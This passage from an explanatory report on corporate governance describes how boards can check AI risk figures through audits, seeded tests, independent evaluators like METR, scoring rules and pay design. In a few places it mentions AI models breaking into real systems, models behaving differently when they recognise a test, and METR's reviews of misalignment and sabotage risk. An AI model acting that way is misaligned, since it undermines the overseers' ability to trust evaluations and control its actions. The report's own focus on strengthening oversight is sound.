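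| Shared dependencies | The agent uses the same model as 24 other systems | Count systems by model, supplier and filter |
| Route to the raw record | A link to the sample, the ten conversations and the name of the reviewer | Keep every system's link behind the combined figure |

The range in the uncertainty row reflects only the small number of leaks. Ten leaks in a random sample of 100,000 are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about 0.5 and 1.8 per 10,000. Like the rule of three, this range applies only to the kind of conversations that reviewers read, so the coverage row must be shown with it.

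Sending directors this much detail on 40 systems would lengthen board packs that are already overloaded. They need it only for the few figures they receive, and it fits in a short paragraph: "The agent leaks about 200 customers' details a month, possibly as many as 370. The leak rate for new accounts is ten times the average. Nobody has checked conversations in other languages. Twenty-four other systems use the same model." The committee can read that in less than a minute, and it raises at least three questions that a yellow square would not.

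## How can a board check the numbers it is given?

Managers could easily falsify the short paragraph about the agent's leaks by reporting 20 leaks instead of 200 or leaving out the sentence about other languages. The committee would see only a more favorable report. Part-time directors can't recalculate every figure, but they can have other people check enough of them that falsifying one isn't worth the risk.

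### When honesty pays

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a gamble, and the same reasoning applies to a false report. The manager gains something, such as a bonus or a launch on schedule. Call that gain G. Let p be the chance that somebody checks the report, d the chance that a check detects the falsehood, and F the penalty. A manager who cares only about the expected result will report honestly if

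p × d × F > G.

Suppose a manager gains 100 from a false report, the penalty for being caught is 500, and checks detect half of false reports. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the chance of a figure being checked is more than 100 ÷ (0.5 × 500), or 40%. If the committee receives 12 AI figures a quarter, somebody would have to check five of them against the raw records each quarter.

| Gain | Penalty | Chance that a check detects | Share of reports to check |
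|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 50% | More than 40% |
| 100 | 500 | 90% | More than 22% |
| 100 | 150 | 50% | Impossible (133%) |
| 100 | 500 | 10% | Impossible (200%) |

In the last two rows, managers gain by misreporting even if the board checks everything. A board whose only sanction is a reduced bonus may be in the third row. The fourth row is common because the detection rate depends on the kind of gaming. Recalculating a figure from raw records will catch altered data almost every time but will miss a changed definition, so a board needs several kinds of check.

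Checks can also falsely accuse honest managers. If this happens 5% of the time, an honest report carries an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.05 × 500, or 10. This reduces the advantage of honesty, so the board needs to check about 44% of reports instead of 40%. A board that punishes every discrepancy as a lie will also teach managers to hide their honest mistakes.

Managers can game a check if they know when it is coming. English hospitals, for example, brought in extra staff for the period when they knew the government was measuring. Checkers should pick which figures to examine at random, and only after managers have submitted them.

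### Auditors who work for the polluter

The best evidence that checking changes what people report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits in three seasons of the year, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the firm.

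*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a market in which factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then around $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half the factories under the usual system. For the rest, they changed four things:

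- They picked the auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the usual system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The table shows the share of dust and soot readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

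| | Auditors' reports | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the dust limit, while the re-checks found that 59% broke it. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution when the researchers assigned and paid them, so the change can't have come only from better firms joining the scheme.

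Six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The average reduction shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

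Re-checks covered only one reading in five, well under the 40% in the worked example, but auditors risk their whole reputation with each reading. If an auditor handles ten factories and each has a one in five chance of a re-check, the auditor has an 11% chance of avoiding re-checks entirely. A board can create the same effect by judging a manager on the whole year's figures when a check finds one of them false.

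Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced all four together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the study had no randomly chosen comparison group without them. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

Checking AI risk differs from checking factory emissions in Gujarat in at least two ways. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar answers, whereas two testers may disagree on what counts as a successful attack on an AI system. The Gujarat regulator also had the power to punish factories, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment, whereas a board overseeing AI has to impose consequences itself.

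### Who counts as independent?

The White House accord seems to let each company choose its own outside auditor, which was the weakness of the usual audit system in Gujarat. Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both meet its terms with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing, or agree a scope so narrow that it left out the largest risks.

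Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. The minimum qualifications and accreditation she recommends would probably bring business to firms like hers and might shut out research groups that have never sought accreditation. Her criticism of the accord still stands, because anyone can read its one page and see that the definitions are missing.

A company can also influence an auditor it doesn't pay. METR, a nonprofit that has tested several of Anthropic's models, did its autumn work on Claude Mythos 5.2 unpaid. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, and named METR as an example. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure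 that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

METR needs Anthropic's permission to return, but it has still published conclusions unfavorable to the company. That is some evidence of independence, though outsiders can't know what METR might have written if it didn't need that permission.

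A board can remove some of this dependence. A 2002 US law, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, requires the audit committee of a listed company to appoint the financial auditor and set its pay. An AI committee could do the same for its evaluator, agree the scope without the product managers, and give the evaluator a fixed term so that nobody can drop it after a bad finding. Choosing the evaluator at random from a panel would copy Gujarat more closely. But 42 audit firms took part in the first year there, and few organisations can test a frontier model, so an AI panel might have only three or four members.

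### What METR could and could not confirm

Outside reviewers can find faults in a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research. It criticised Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model for counting one missing answer as negative, for its small sample, and for the way it framed its questions. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

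In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic judged the risk low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

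A manager could truthfully tell directors that "METR agrees the risk is low" and leave out METR's reasons. The committee needs those reasons too, since a risk that is low because models are limited will rise as they improve, while one kept low by safeguards might not.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review but cut nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes. METR's access has varied. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions and also questioned staff.

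Somebody who reads only a company's report can't find what the company left out. Anthropic had missed one of the four incidents in which its models broke into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missing records in August while collecting material to send to METR. The request for raw records led Anthropic to find the gap before METR had found anything.

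METR has had better access since then. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Under these terms, six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

The company can still remove confidential details. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but METR thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by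 then.

When a manager reports that a figure is "below" a line, a board should ask for the estimate and its range. Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two but it considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but Gujarat's auditors also reported figures just below a limit, and theirs were often false.

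Directors can read their own company's secrets, so their copy of an evaluator's report need not be redacted. The committee should receive the full report directly from the evaluator, as it stood before managers commented on it, with a list of later changes.

An evaluator who covers several companies can also show a board how its company compares with the others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked.

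Better access will not let outsiders verify every claim. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because they don't make standardised claims about risk that anybody could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might resist human control. METR (2026) had a similar difficulty when reviewing an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, because a test is weaker evidence if the model recognises it as a test. An outside evaluator can confirm a company's leak rate much more firmly than its claim that a model has no harmful aims.

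### Taking people out of the chain

A company can also reduce the number of people who handle a figure before directors see it. China did this nationally with air pollution data. Local officials had reported pollution levels to a central government that judged them partly on the results. In 2014, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), the government began to install stations that sent their readings automatically.

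*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the fact that cities switched to automated reporting of air pollution on different days. Actual pollution should not jump on the day a machine takes over the reporting, so a sudden jump in the reported figure suggests that the reporting changed. The study made 654 before-and-after comparisons for PM10, the particles small enough to inhale. Reported levels rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The old reports had therefore shown about a quarter less pollution than the new ones (1 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.74).

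Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting had been greater in cities with dirtier air and lower incomes. Like the banks that were short of capital, these cities had the most reason to under-report. New instruments might read higher than old ones even without cheating, but that would not obviously explain why the gap was larger in poorer cities. After the switch, people searched online more for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the old figures had led some to protect themselves too little.

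Cheating continued after monitoring was automated. In 2016, officials in Xi'an got into monitoring stations and blocked the air intakes with cotton, and a court later jailed seven people. Automation protected the readings as they were sent from the sensor to the capital, so the officials interfered with the air that reached the sensor.

The invented company could send the agent's logs straight to a store that the product team can't edit, and have internal audit's software calculate the leak rate there. This would remove the weekly note, the manager's summary and the executives' agreed wording from the process. The product team could still decide what the agent logs, and someone would still have to define a leak.

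### Planting known failures

A *seeded test* is a known failure that somebody plants to see whether monitoring catches it. Seeded tests help estimate how many failures the monitor misses, which its own statistics don't show. For example, if internal audit plants 50 artificial leaks in a month of the agent's conversations and the monitor flags 40 of them, it catches about 80%. If it also flagged 160 real leaks, the true number was probably about 160 ÷ 0.8, or 200. With only 50 planted leaks, anything from roughly 180 to 240 is plausible.

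Duflo and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman's theoretical argument for planting failures, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. They treated their surprise re-checks as a good substitute, since pollution already varies by chance. An AI company needs planted failures more than they did, because real leaks are rare and nobody knows where they are.

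Airports have long used both planted images and undercover tests. Software inserts pictures of guns or bombs into the X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices, which also keeps screeners alert. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. The agent's leaks occur in one conversation in 10,000, so reviewers may miss many of them. Undercover tests examine the whole checkpoint. In 2015, US government investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screening in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News.

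The people being tested must not recognise the test, as a 1985 study of drug-testing laboratories shows. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control studied 13 laboratories that tested urine for drug treatment clinics, and had the clinics send in prepared samples as if they came from patients. Error rates on the samples containing cocaine ranged from 0% to 100% across the laboratories. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests, just as an AI model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation.

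Test cases can be disguised as real ones, though it takes work. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the police, put 973 fake cases into its normal workload between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

Seeded tests have two main weaknesses. They measure how well the monitor catches the kinds of failure that the planter thought of, so a test with 50 artificial leaks of home addresses doesn't show whether the monitor would catch a leak of medical details. They can also contaminate the real records, so the company needs a sealed list of the planted cases, both to remove them from its leak figures and to stop staff from explaining away a real leak as a test. Internal audit should hold the list, because a product team that had seen it could tune the monitor to catch those 50 cases.

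### Changing definitions in the open

The company can catch a changed definition by running the old and new versions side by side. Suppose the agent leaked 600 customers' details last quarter, and this quarter the managers decide that a name and postcode no longer count.

| | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 600 | 630 |
| New definition | Not calculated | 390 |

A board that saw only the headline figure would think leaks had fallen by 35%, when under the old definition they had risen by 5%. If managers also apply the new definition to last quarter's records, directors can see how much of any later change is real. An extra line like this would have shown the effect of Silicon Valley Bank's change to its assumption about depositors.

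When the definition of a metric changes, the company should keep both the old and new versions for about a year. For the agent's attack success rate, this means running the old set of attacks alongside the new one. Managers should also give their reason for a change before anybody calculates its effect on the figure, which makes it harder to try several definitions and keep the most flattering one.

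This check works only if somebody notices that a definition has changed. Managers can change a measure without changing its wording, for example by telling reviewers to be less strict. To catch that, a company can keep 200 old conversations with agreed answers and have reviewers judge them again each quarter. An old test set becomes less useful as staff train the agent on it, and a supplier may withdraw the old model, so nobody can rerun it. Sometimes the new definition is better, and the board should then drop the old one after a year of overlap.

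### Checkers inside the company

In most companies, internal audit will have to plant the failures, draw the samples and keep calculating the metrics under their old definitions. Its staff know the systems and can look at records every week, which no outside firm will do. The profession's global standards expect the board to approve the appointment and removal of the chief auditor. The chief auditor should also meet the committee every quarter without executives in the room, because a private meeting requested only in an emergency would arouse suspicion.

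Auditors who are independent on paper may still not investigate problems. Wells Fargo's internal auditors had access to information about sales abuses, but according to the directors' investigation, they did not think it was their job to look for the root causes. Internal auditors also work for the company, may own its shares, and often come from finance. A team that can't judge the quality of a set of test attacks will just check and report whether the product team ran them. The committee can pay for outside specialists to join the audit team, or ask the team to repeat one test each quarter from raw data.

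Staff outside the audit team know things that no sample will show, such as which test a team quietly dropped. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in its 2024 study of 1,921 workplace frauds that tips had exposed 43% of them, about three times as many as internal audit. More than half the tips came from employees. The study covers only detected frauds, and misleading AI figures are rarely fraud, but it suggests that a board with no way to hear from staff lacks one of its best sources of information.

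A reporting channel only works if people trust it. Several former Wells Fargo employees said the bank fired them after they called its ethics line. A director who sees no reports therefore needs to know whether staff would use the channel. The board can ask them in an anonymous survey, and can also ask the people closest to each system whether they believe the figure that went to the board. If managers rate the agent green and most of its engineers would not, the disagreement is worth an hour of the committee's time.

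Some tips will be mistaken or malicious. In 2023, OpenAI's directors relied on a memo whose author had not checked all of its claims. Someone independent of the accused manager should check each tip against the records before directors act on it.

### Reading the raw cases

Directors can also read conversations themselves to check how staff apply the definition of a leak. Internal audit could give the committee the ten conversations that the engineer counted as leaks, and ten that reviewers looked at twice and then cleared. If reviewers wrongly clear one doubtful case in five, ten such cases will include at least one mistake 89% of the time. Directors can't measure the leak rate by reading 20 random conversations, because they would have only about a 0.2% chance of seeing even one leak.

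Reading individual cases also shows directors harm that a leak rate of 0.01% does not convey, such as a customer learning that a violent former partner has received her new address. But one terrible case may lead a committee to spend the year on a rare problem, so directors should read the cases alongside the rate. Internal audit has to choose the cases, or managers will supply mild ones. It should also remove customers' names before the directors see them.

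AI can review far more records than a board committee or audit team could. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, software picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. But the first search, which an AI system had also carried out, missed an incident, so even a thorough AI review can look in the wrong place.

Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the assessment. A model may miss the same problems as the system it reviews, especially if the same company trained both. The invented company should use a reader from a different supplier than the agent's, test it with planted leaks, and have people check some of the conversations it passed as clean. Managers shouldn't write its instructions, since a reader told to report only "confirmed, material" leaks will report few.

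### Scoring managers' forecasts

Estimates of future risk have no raw record to check, but the board can compare them with what later happens. Suppose managers tell the committee that each of 40 systems has a 2% chance of a serious failure next quarter, when the true chance is 20%. The managers' estimate implies about 0.8 failures, but about eight systems will fail.

One quarter is usually enough to expose an error this large. If the managers' 2% forecast were right and the systems failed independently, three or more would fail in fewer than 5% of quarters, and the chance of eight failures would be about one in a million. If the true chance were 20%, three or more would fail in 99% of quarters.

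A scoring rule turns the comparison into a number that the board can follow over time. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple one in 1950. For each forecast, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square the difference, and average the results. Zero is perfect, and somebody who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. With eight failures among 40 systems, the managers' 2% forecast gets

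(8 × 0.98<sup>2</sup> + 32 × 0.02<sup>2</sup>) ÷ 40 ≈ 0.192.

An honest forecast of 20% gets

(8 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 32 × 0.2<sup>2</sup>) ÷ 40 = 0.16.

The *Brier score* penalises understatement because, if the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)<sup>2</sup>.

The first part reflects the luck in the events themselves, so no forecast can change it. The second part is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance, so managers who wanted the best score would report what they believed. Here the understatement adds 0.18<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.032.

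Managers who believed their own 2% forecast would have expected a penalty of about 0.02, so 0.192 is almost ten times worse than they implied. A director who knows only that zero is perfect might still find it respectable. The committee should therefore ask for the expected score alongside the actual one, and for the score of a simple alternative forecast, such as last year's failure rate. A company can also improve its average without forecasting any better. If managers add 60 trivial systems that never fail and forecast zero for each, the score drops from 0.192 to 0.077. The board should fix the list of systems and the definition of a serious failure before the quarter begins.

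The scores are less informative when systems share a model. If all 40 fail together or not at all, and the true chance of failure is 20% a quarter, the company has a 41% chance of going a whole year without a failure. The 2% forecast would then look excellent.

Forecast scores are least informative for rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance and managers forecast 0.1%. Their expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than an honest forecaster's. The *logarithmic score* penalizes forecasters more heavily when an event they called nearly impossible happens, so the same understatement makes their expected score about 25% worse. With either score, a board needs many forecasts to distinguish honest managers from those who understate the risk, and a company may never have enough catastrophes to make the comparison.

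Directors can instead check the assumptions behind the estimate against events. The estimate of a 1% yearly risk of a major leak from the agent was based on only ten serious attacks a year. If the company records 12 in the first quarter, that suggests nearly 50 a year and a risk close to 5%, and the committee can act before a major leak happens.

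## Should executives' pay depend on the indicators?

Managers who benefit from a false figure often do so partly through higher pay. Directors set executives' pay, so they could reward the people who run the customer-service agent whenever its leak rate falls. That would encourage managers to make the agent safer, but also to make it look safer than it is.

### The case for a link

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a chief executive who has promised customers a launch date and reserved the computing power for it. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a shortfall in the quarter's results. Sharma writes that unless the board will accept a missed target, the safety team has to argue with people whose own targets depend on the launch.

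Suppose an executive at the invented company earns $100,000 for launching a new version of the agent by spring, and nothing for preventing a leak. Delaying the launch to fix the privacy filter would cost the executive $100,000 and benefit customers who will never hear about it. Every financial reward favours growth and speed, so a safety bonus would at least give the executive some financial reason to be careful. A measure with no consequences also tends to go unread, as the Scottish hospital reports did.

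### Paying for one task among several

The best-known argument against the bonus comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which models an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying more for a measured task draws attention away from the others. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, may teach what the test covers and neglect curiosity and clear thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be best even when good measures exist and employees respond strongly to bonuses.

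Their reasoning also counts against pay plans that reward only growth, because safety is harder to measure than revenue. A board that follows it would consider reducing the growth bonus before adding a safety bonus. Few boards will want to do that while rivals offer executives large rewards for growth.

A simple version of the model shows what happens when managers can raise one reported number in two ways. Let r be real improvement in the agent and s the improvement that comes from presentation, such as training the agent on familiar test attacks. The board sees only the total, r + s, and pays w for each unit of it. The cost of each kind of effort rises with its square, and real improvement costs k times as much as presentation. The manager chooses r and s to maximise

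w(r + s) − ½kr<sup>2</sup> − ½s<sup>2</sup>.

The manager keeps adding each kind of effort until one more unit costs as much as it pays, which gives r = w ÷ k and s = w. Presentation's share of the reported improvement is therefore

s ÷ (r + s) = k ÷ (k + 1).

If real improvement costs four times as much as presentation, k is 4 and 80% of the reported gain is presentation, whatever the pay rate, w. At a rate of 4, the manager makes one unit of real improvement and four of presentation, and the board sees a gain of five. At a rate of 8, the manager makes two units of real improvement and eight of presentation, and the board sees a gain of ten.

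So a larger bonus produces more safety, but it widens the gap between reported and actual safety from four units to eight. Directors who knew k could adjust the figure, but k varies between managers. The result is worse if the two kinds of effort compete for the same hours. In that case, if an hour of presentation always moves the number further than an hour of real work, the manager does no real work.

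The share changes only if k, the difficulty of presentation relative to real improvement, changes. If fresh attacks and unannounced recounts make presentation as hard as real improvement, the share falls to half, and if they make it four times as hard, to 20%. A board therefore needs working checks before it ties pay to an indicator, and more checks afterwards, because a bonus raises the gain from lying. In the earlier example, a false report gained a manager 100 and the board had to check 40% of reports. If a bonus raises the gain to 150, the board has to check 60%.

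### When a low count means silence

Counts of errors pose a different problem, because the people who make the errors often decide whether to report them. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied drug errors in eight hospital units and found higher rates of detected errors in units whose members rated their nurse manager more highly. She had expected the better-led units to have fewer errors.

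According to Edmondson, a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that a nurse in one of the strict units who had made a mistake recalled being made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad", while managers in the open units discussed their own mistakes with staff.

Suppose one hospital unit makes 20 errors and reports three quarters of them, while another makes 40 and reports a tenth. The safer unit reports 15 errors and the more dangerous one reports four, so a bonus for low counts would go to the manager of the more dangerous unit. It would also encourage the safer unit's manager to discourage reports, which is much easier than preventing errors. Nurses who expect punishment keep quiet about errors, just as a chief executive tells a tough board less.

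Eight units are too few to settle the matter, and a unit with sicker patients may make more errors for reasons unrelated to its manager. *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, a later study by Vogus and Sutcliffe, covered 78 nursing units in ten hospitals. Units where nurses watched closely for possible failures reported fewer errors, particularly if the nurses also trusted their manager. Good leadership can therefore go with either a high or a low count of reported errors, so the count alone is a poor basis for pay.

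Aviation encourages people to report mistakes by protecting those who do. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected reports of such mistakes and removed the names. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

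The scheme has received more than two million reports, and from February 2009 US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash. Alarms, training and aircraft improved over the same decades, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed to that record. NASA warns that the reports cannot show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

Reports also help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters near the airport had set off an airliner's collision alarm at least once a month from 2011 to 2024.

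An AI company could copy the immunity by promising not to punish engineers who promptly report a leak they caused. It should not tie pay to a high number of reports, or staff will send in trivial ones.

### Keeping the measure uncertain

A board can also make the indicators harder to game by not telling managers which one will decide their bonus. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employee with two tasks who knows which one is easier, while the employer does not. If the pay formula is public, the employee concentrates on the easier task. If the employee is risk-averse and can't tell which task will earn more, they spread their effort across both.

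For example, suppose a manager has ten hours to spend on improving the agent's privacy scores, and each hour adds 12 points to the English score or 8 to the Spanish one. If the bonus is the average of the two scores, the manager earns 60 by spending all ten hours on English but 52 by spending six on English and four on Spanish, and so does no work on Spanish. Suppose instead that the board tosses a coin at the end of the year and pays on one score only. A manager who spends all ten hours on English then earns either 120 or nothing. A manager whose satisfaction rises with the square root of pay does best by spending six hours on English and four on Spanish, and earns either 72 or 32.

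The uncertain scheme costs the company more because it makes the manager's pay a gamble. To this manager, an even chance of 72 or 32 is worth the same as a certain 50, so the company would have to raise the bonus rate by a fifth to make up for the lost 60. A manager who cares only about average pay would still spend all ten hours on English. Ederer and colleagues find settings in which the uncertain scheme beats the public one despite the added risk, but their result is theoretical, and nobody has tried the scheme on executives who report AI risk.

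Secrecy would also be awkward in practice. Listed US companies must explain to shareholders how they set their top executives' pay. Directors who choose the measure after seeing the results could pick one that makes a chief executive they like look good. A board can get much of the benefit of secrecy by publishing the definition of a leak and the bonus formula, and concealing only which conversations, languages and attacks the auditors will use.

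### Companies that have tried it

Safety bonuses have a poor reputation partly because of Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. An explosion on the rig in 2010 killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The next year the company told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, judged by the rate and potential severity of recorded injuries, and paid executives safety bonuses on that basis. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money, about $250,000, to a fund for the victims' families. The bonus formula had the same fault as BP's injury rates.

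In May 2024 Microsoft promised to tie part of its senior leaders' pay to security. Hackers that it linked to China had read senior US officials' emails in 2023, and a government review had blamed the company's security culture. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller bonus for 2024, and the board cut it by about half, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79 million, because most of it came in shares.

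Security then became a fixed part of the formula. It determines 10% of Nadella's cash bonus, or $750,000 at target, according to Microsoft's October 2025 statement to shareholders. The directors scored him at 140% out of a possible 200% on security, which earned him about $1.05 million. Their published reasons include the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. These reasons describe activities and include no figures for breaches or affected customers, so a director could not use them to tell whether Microsoft's products had become harder to attack.

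The sum is also small beside the rest of Nadella's pay. The security score could change his pay by at most $1.5 million. His target award of $50 million in shares depended on revenue growth and then on how Microsoft's shareholder returns ranked against those of other large companies. That ranking alone could change the award by $37.5 million, 25 times as much.

Nobody has shown whether linking pay to security made Microsoft safer. In July 2025, just after the first pay year ended, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in its SharePoint software. This is weak evidence against the link, because attackers probe Microsoft constantly and the flaws may have predated the bonus. *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella's pay fell by about 6% to $90.6 million in the following pay year, and that weaker revenue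 from Xbox content reduced his cash bonus.

Other evidence suggests that boards score such goals generously. The law professors Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett studied large US companies that tied pay to environmental and social targets. Executives missed all of those targets at about 2% of the companies, and missed all of their financial targets at 22%. Easy targets and lenient scoring are likelier explanations for this gap than executives being unusually good at social goals.

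AI rarely appears in pay plans. *AI in Incentive Plans*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, counts 58 companies that included it, among about 2,500 that filed shareholder statements in 2026. Only about seven of the 58 (12%) used an explicit AI metric. Batish and Gordon, in *AI as a Performance Metric*, see AI goals becoming more common at a time when companies expect executives to find efficiencies with AI. A bonus for adopting AI faster would add to the pressure that a safety bonus is supposed to offset.

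No frontier developer appears to have disclosed a plan that pays executives for a measured improvement in the safety of its models. Microsoft also develops models, but its bonus covers cybersecurity. Anthropic filed a prospectus for a public share sale in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Sharma gives the company more credit for its safeguards, which include a board committee on safety and a process that can delay a release. The pay of the chief executive and one other officer would matter most, because they make the final judgement on whether Anthropic's risk assessments are adequate, as Sharma also notes.

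### Which numbers could carry pay

Executives' pay can depend on an indicator if someone outside their control produces it, if making the figure look better is harder than making a real improvement, and if the events are common enough that luck does not decide the bonus. The agent's leak rate could meet these conditions, provided that internal audit draws the sample from the raw logs in every language. If auditors expect ten leaks in a monthly sample, they may find anything from four to 17 by chance, so a monthly bonus would depend largely on luck. Over a year they would expect about 120 leaks, and a fall to 60 would clearly exceed chance variation.

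| Indicator | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate that internal audit counts from raw logs | Could carry pay, yearly | Leaks are frequent and an outsider can recount them |
| Attack success rate on fresh attacks from outside testers | Could carry pay if the judge and the number of tries stay fixed | Managers can't train the agent on attacks they haven't seen |
| Share of planted failures that the monitor catches | Could carry pay if internal audit keeps the list | The product team doesn't know which cases count |
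| Attack success rate on the team's own test set | Inform only | Memorising the attacks is cheap |
| Staff reports, near misses and customer complaints | Inform only | Discouraging reports lowers the count |
| Flags from monitoring software | Inform only | A weaker monitor raises fewer flags |
| Tests of dangerous abilities and estimates of rare disasters | Inform only | They rest on judgement, and events are too rare to correct them |

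The bonus should rise gradually as the indicator improves. A single pass mark would encourage results to cluster just inside it, as inspectors found in English ambulance records, where response times bunched just below the eight-minute target.

The last row of the table covers a frontier developer's gravest risks, so no bonus formula can reward executives for reducing them. The board can still stop rewarding executives for ignoring those risks. Sharma suggests that the finance chief model a 90-day delay before each launch, including its effect on executives' pay. The board could then promise that a pause for safety will not cost anybody a bonus. Managers might blame ordinary delays on safety, but that would harm the company far less than a rushed release.

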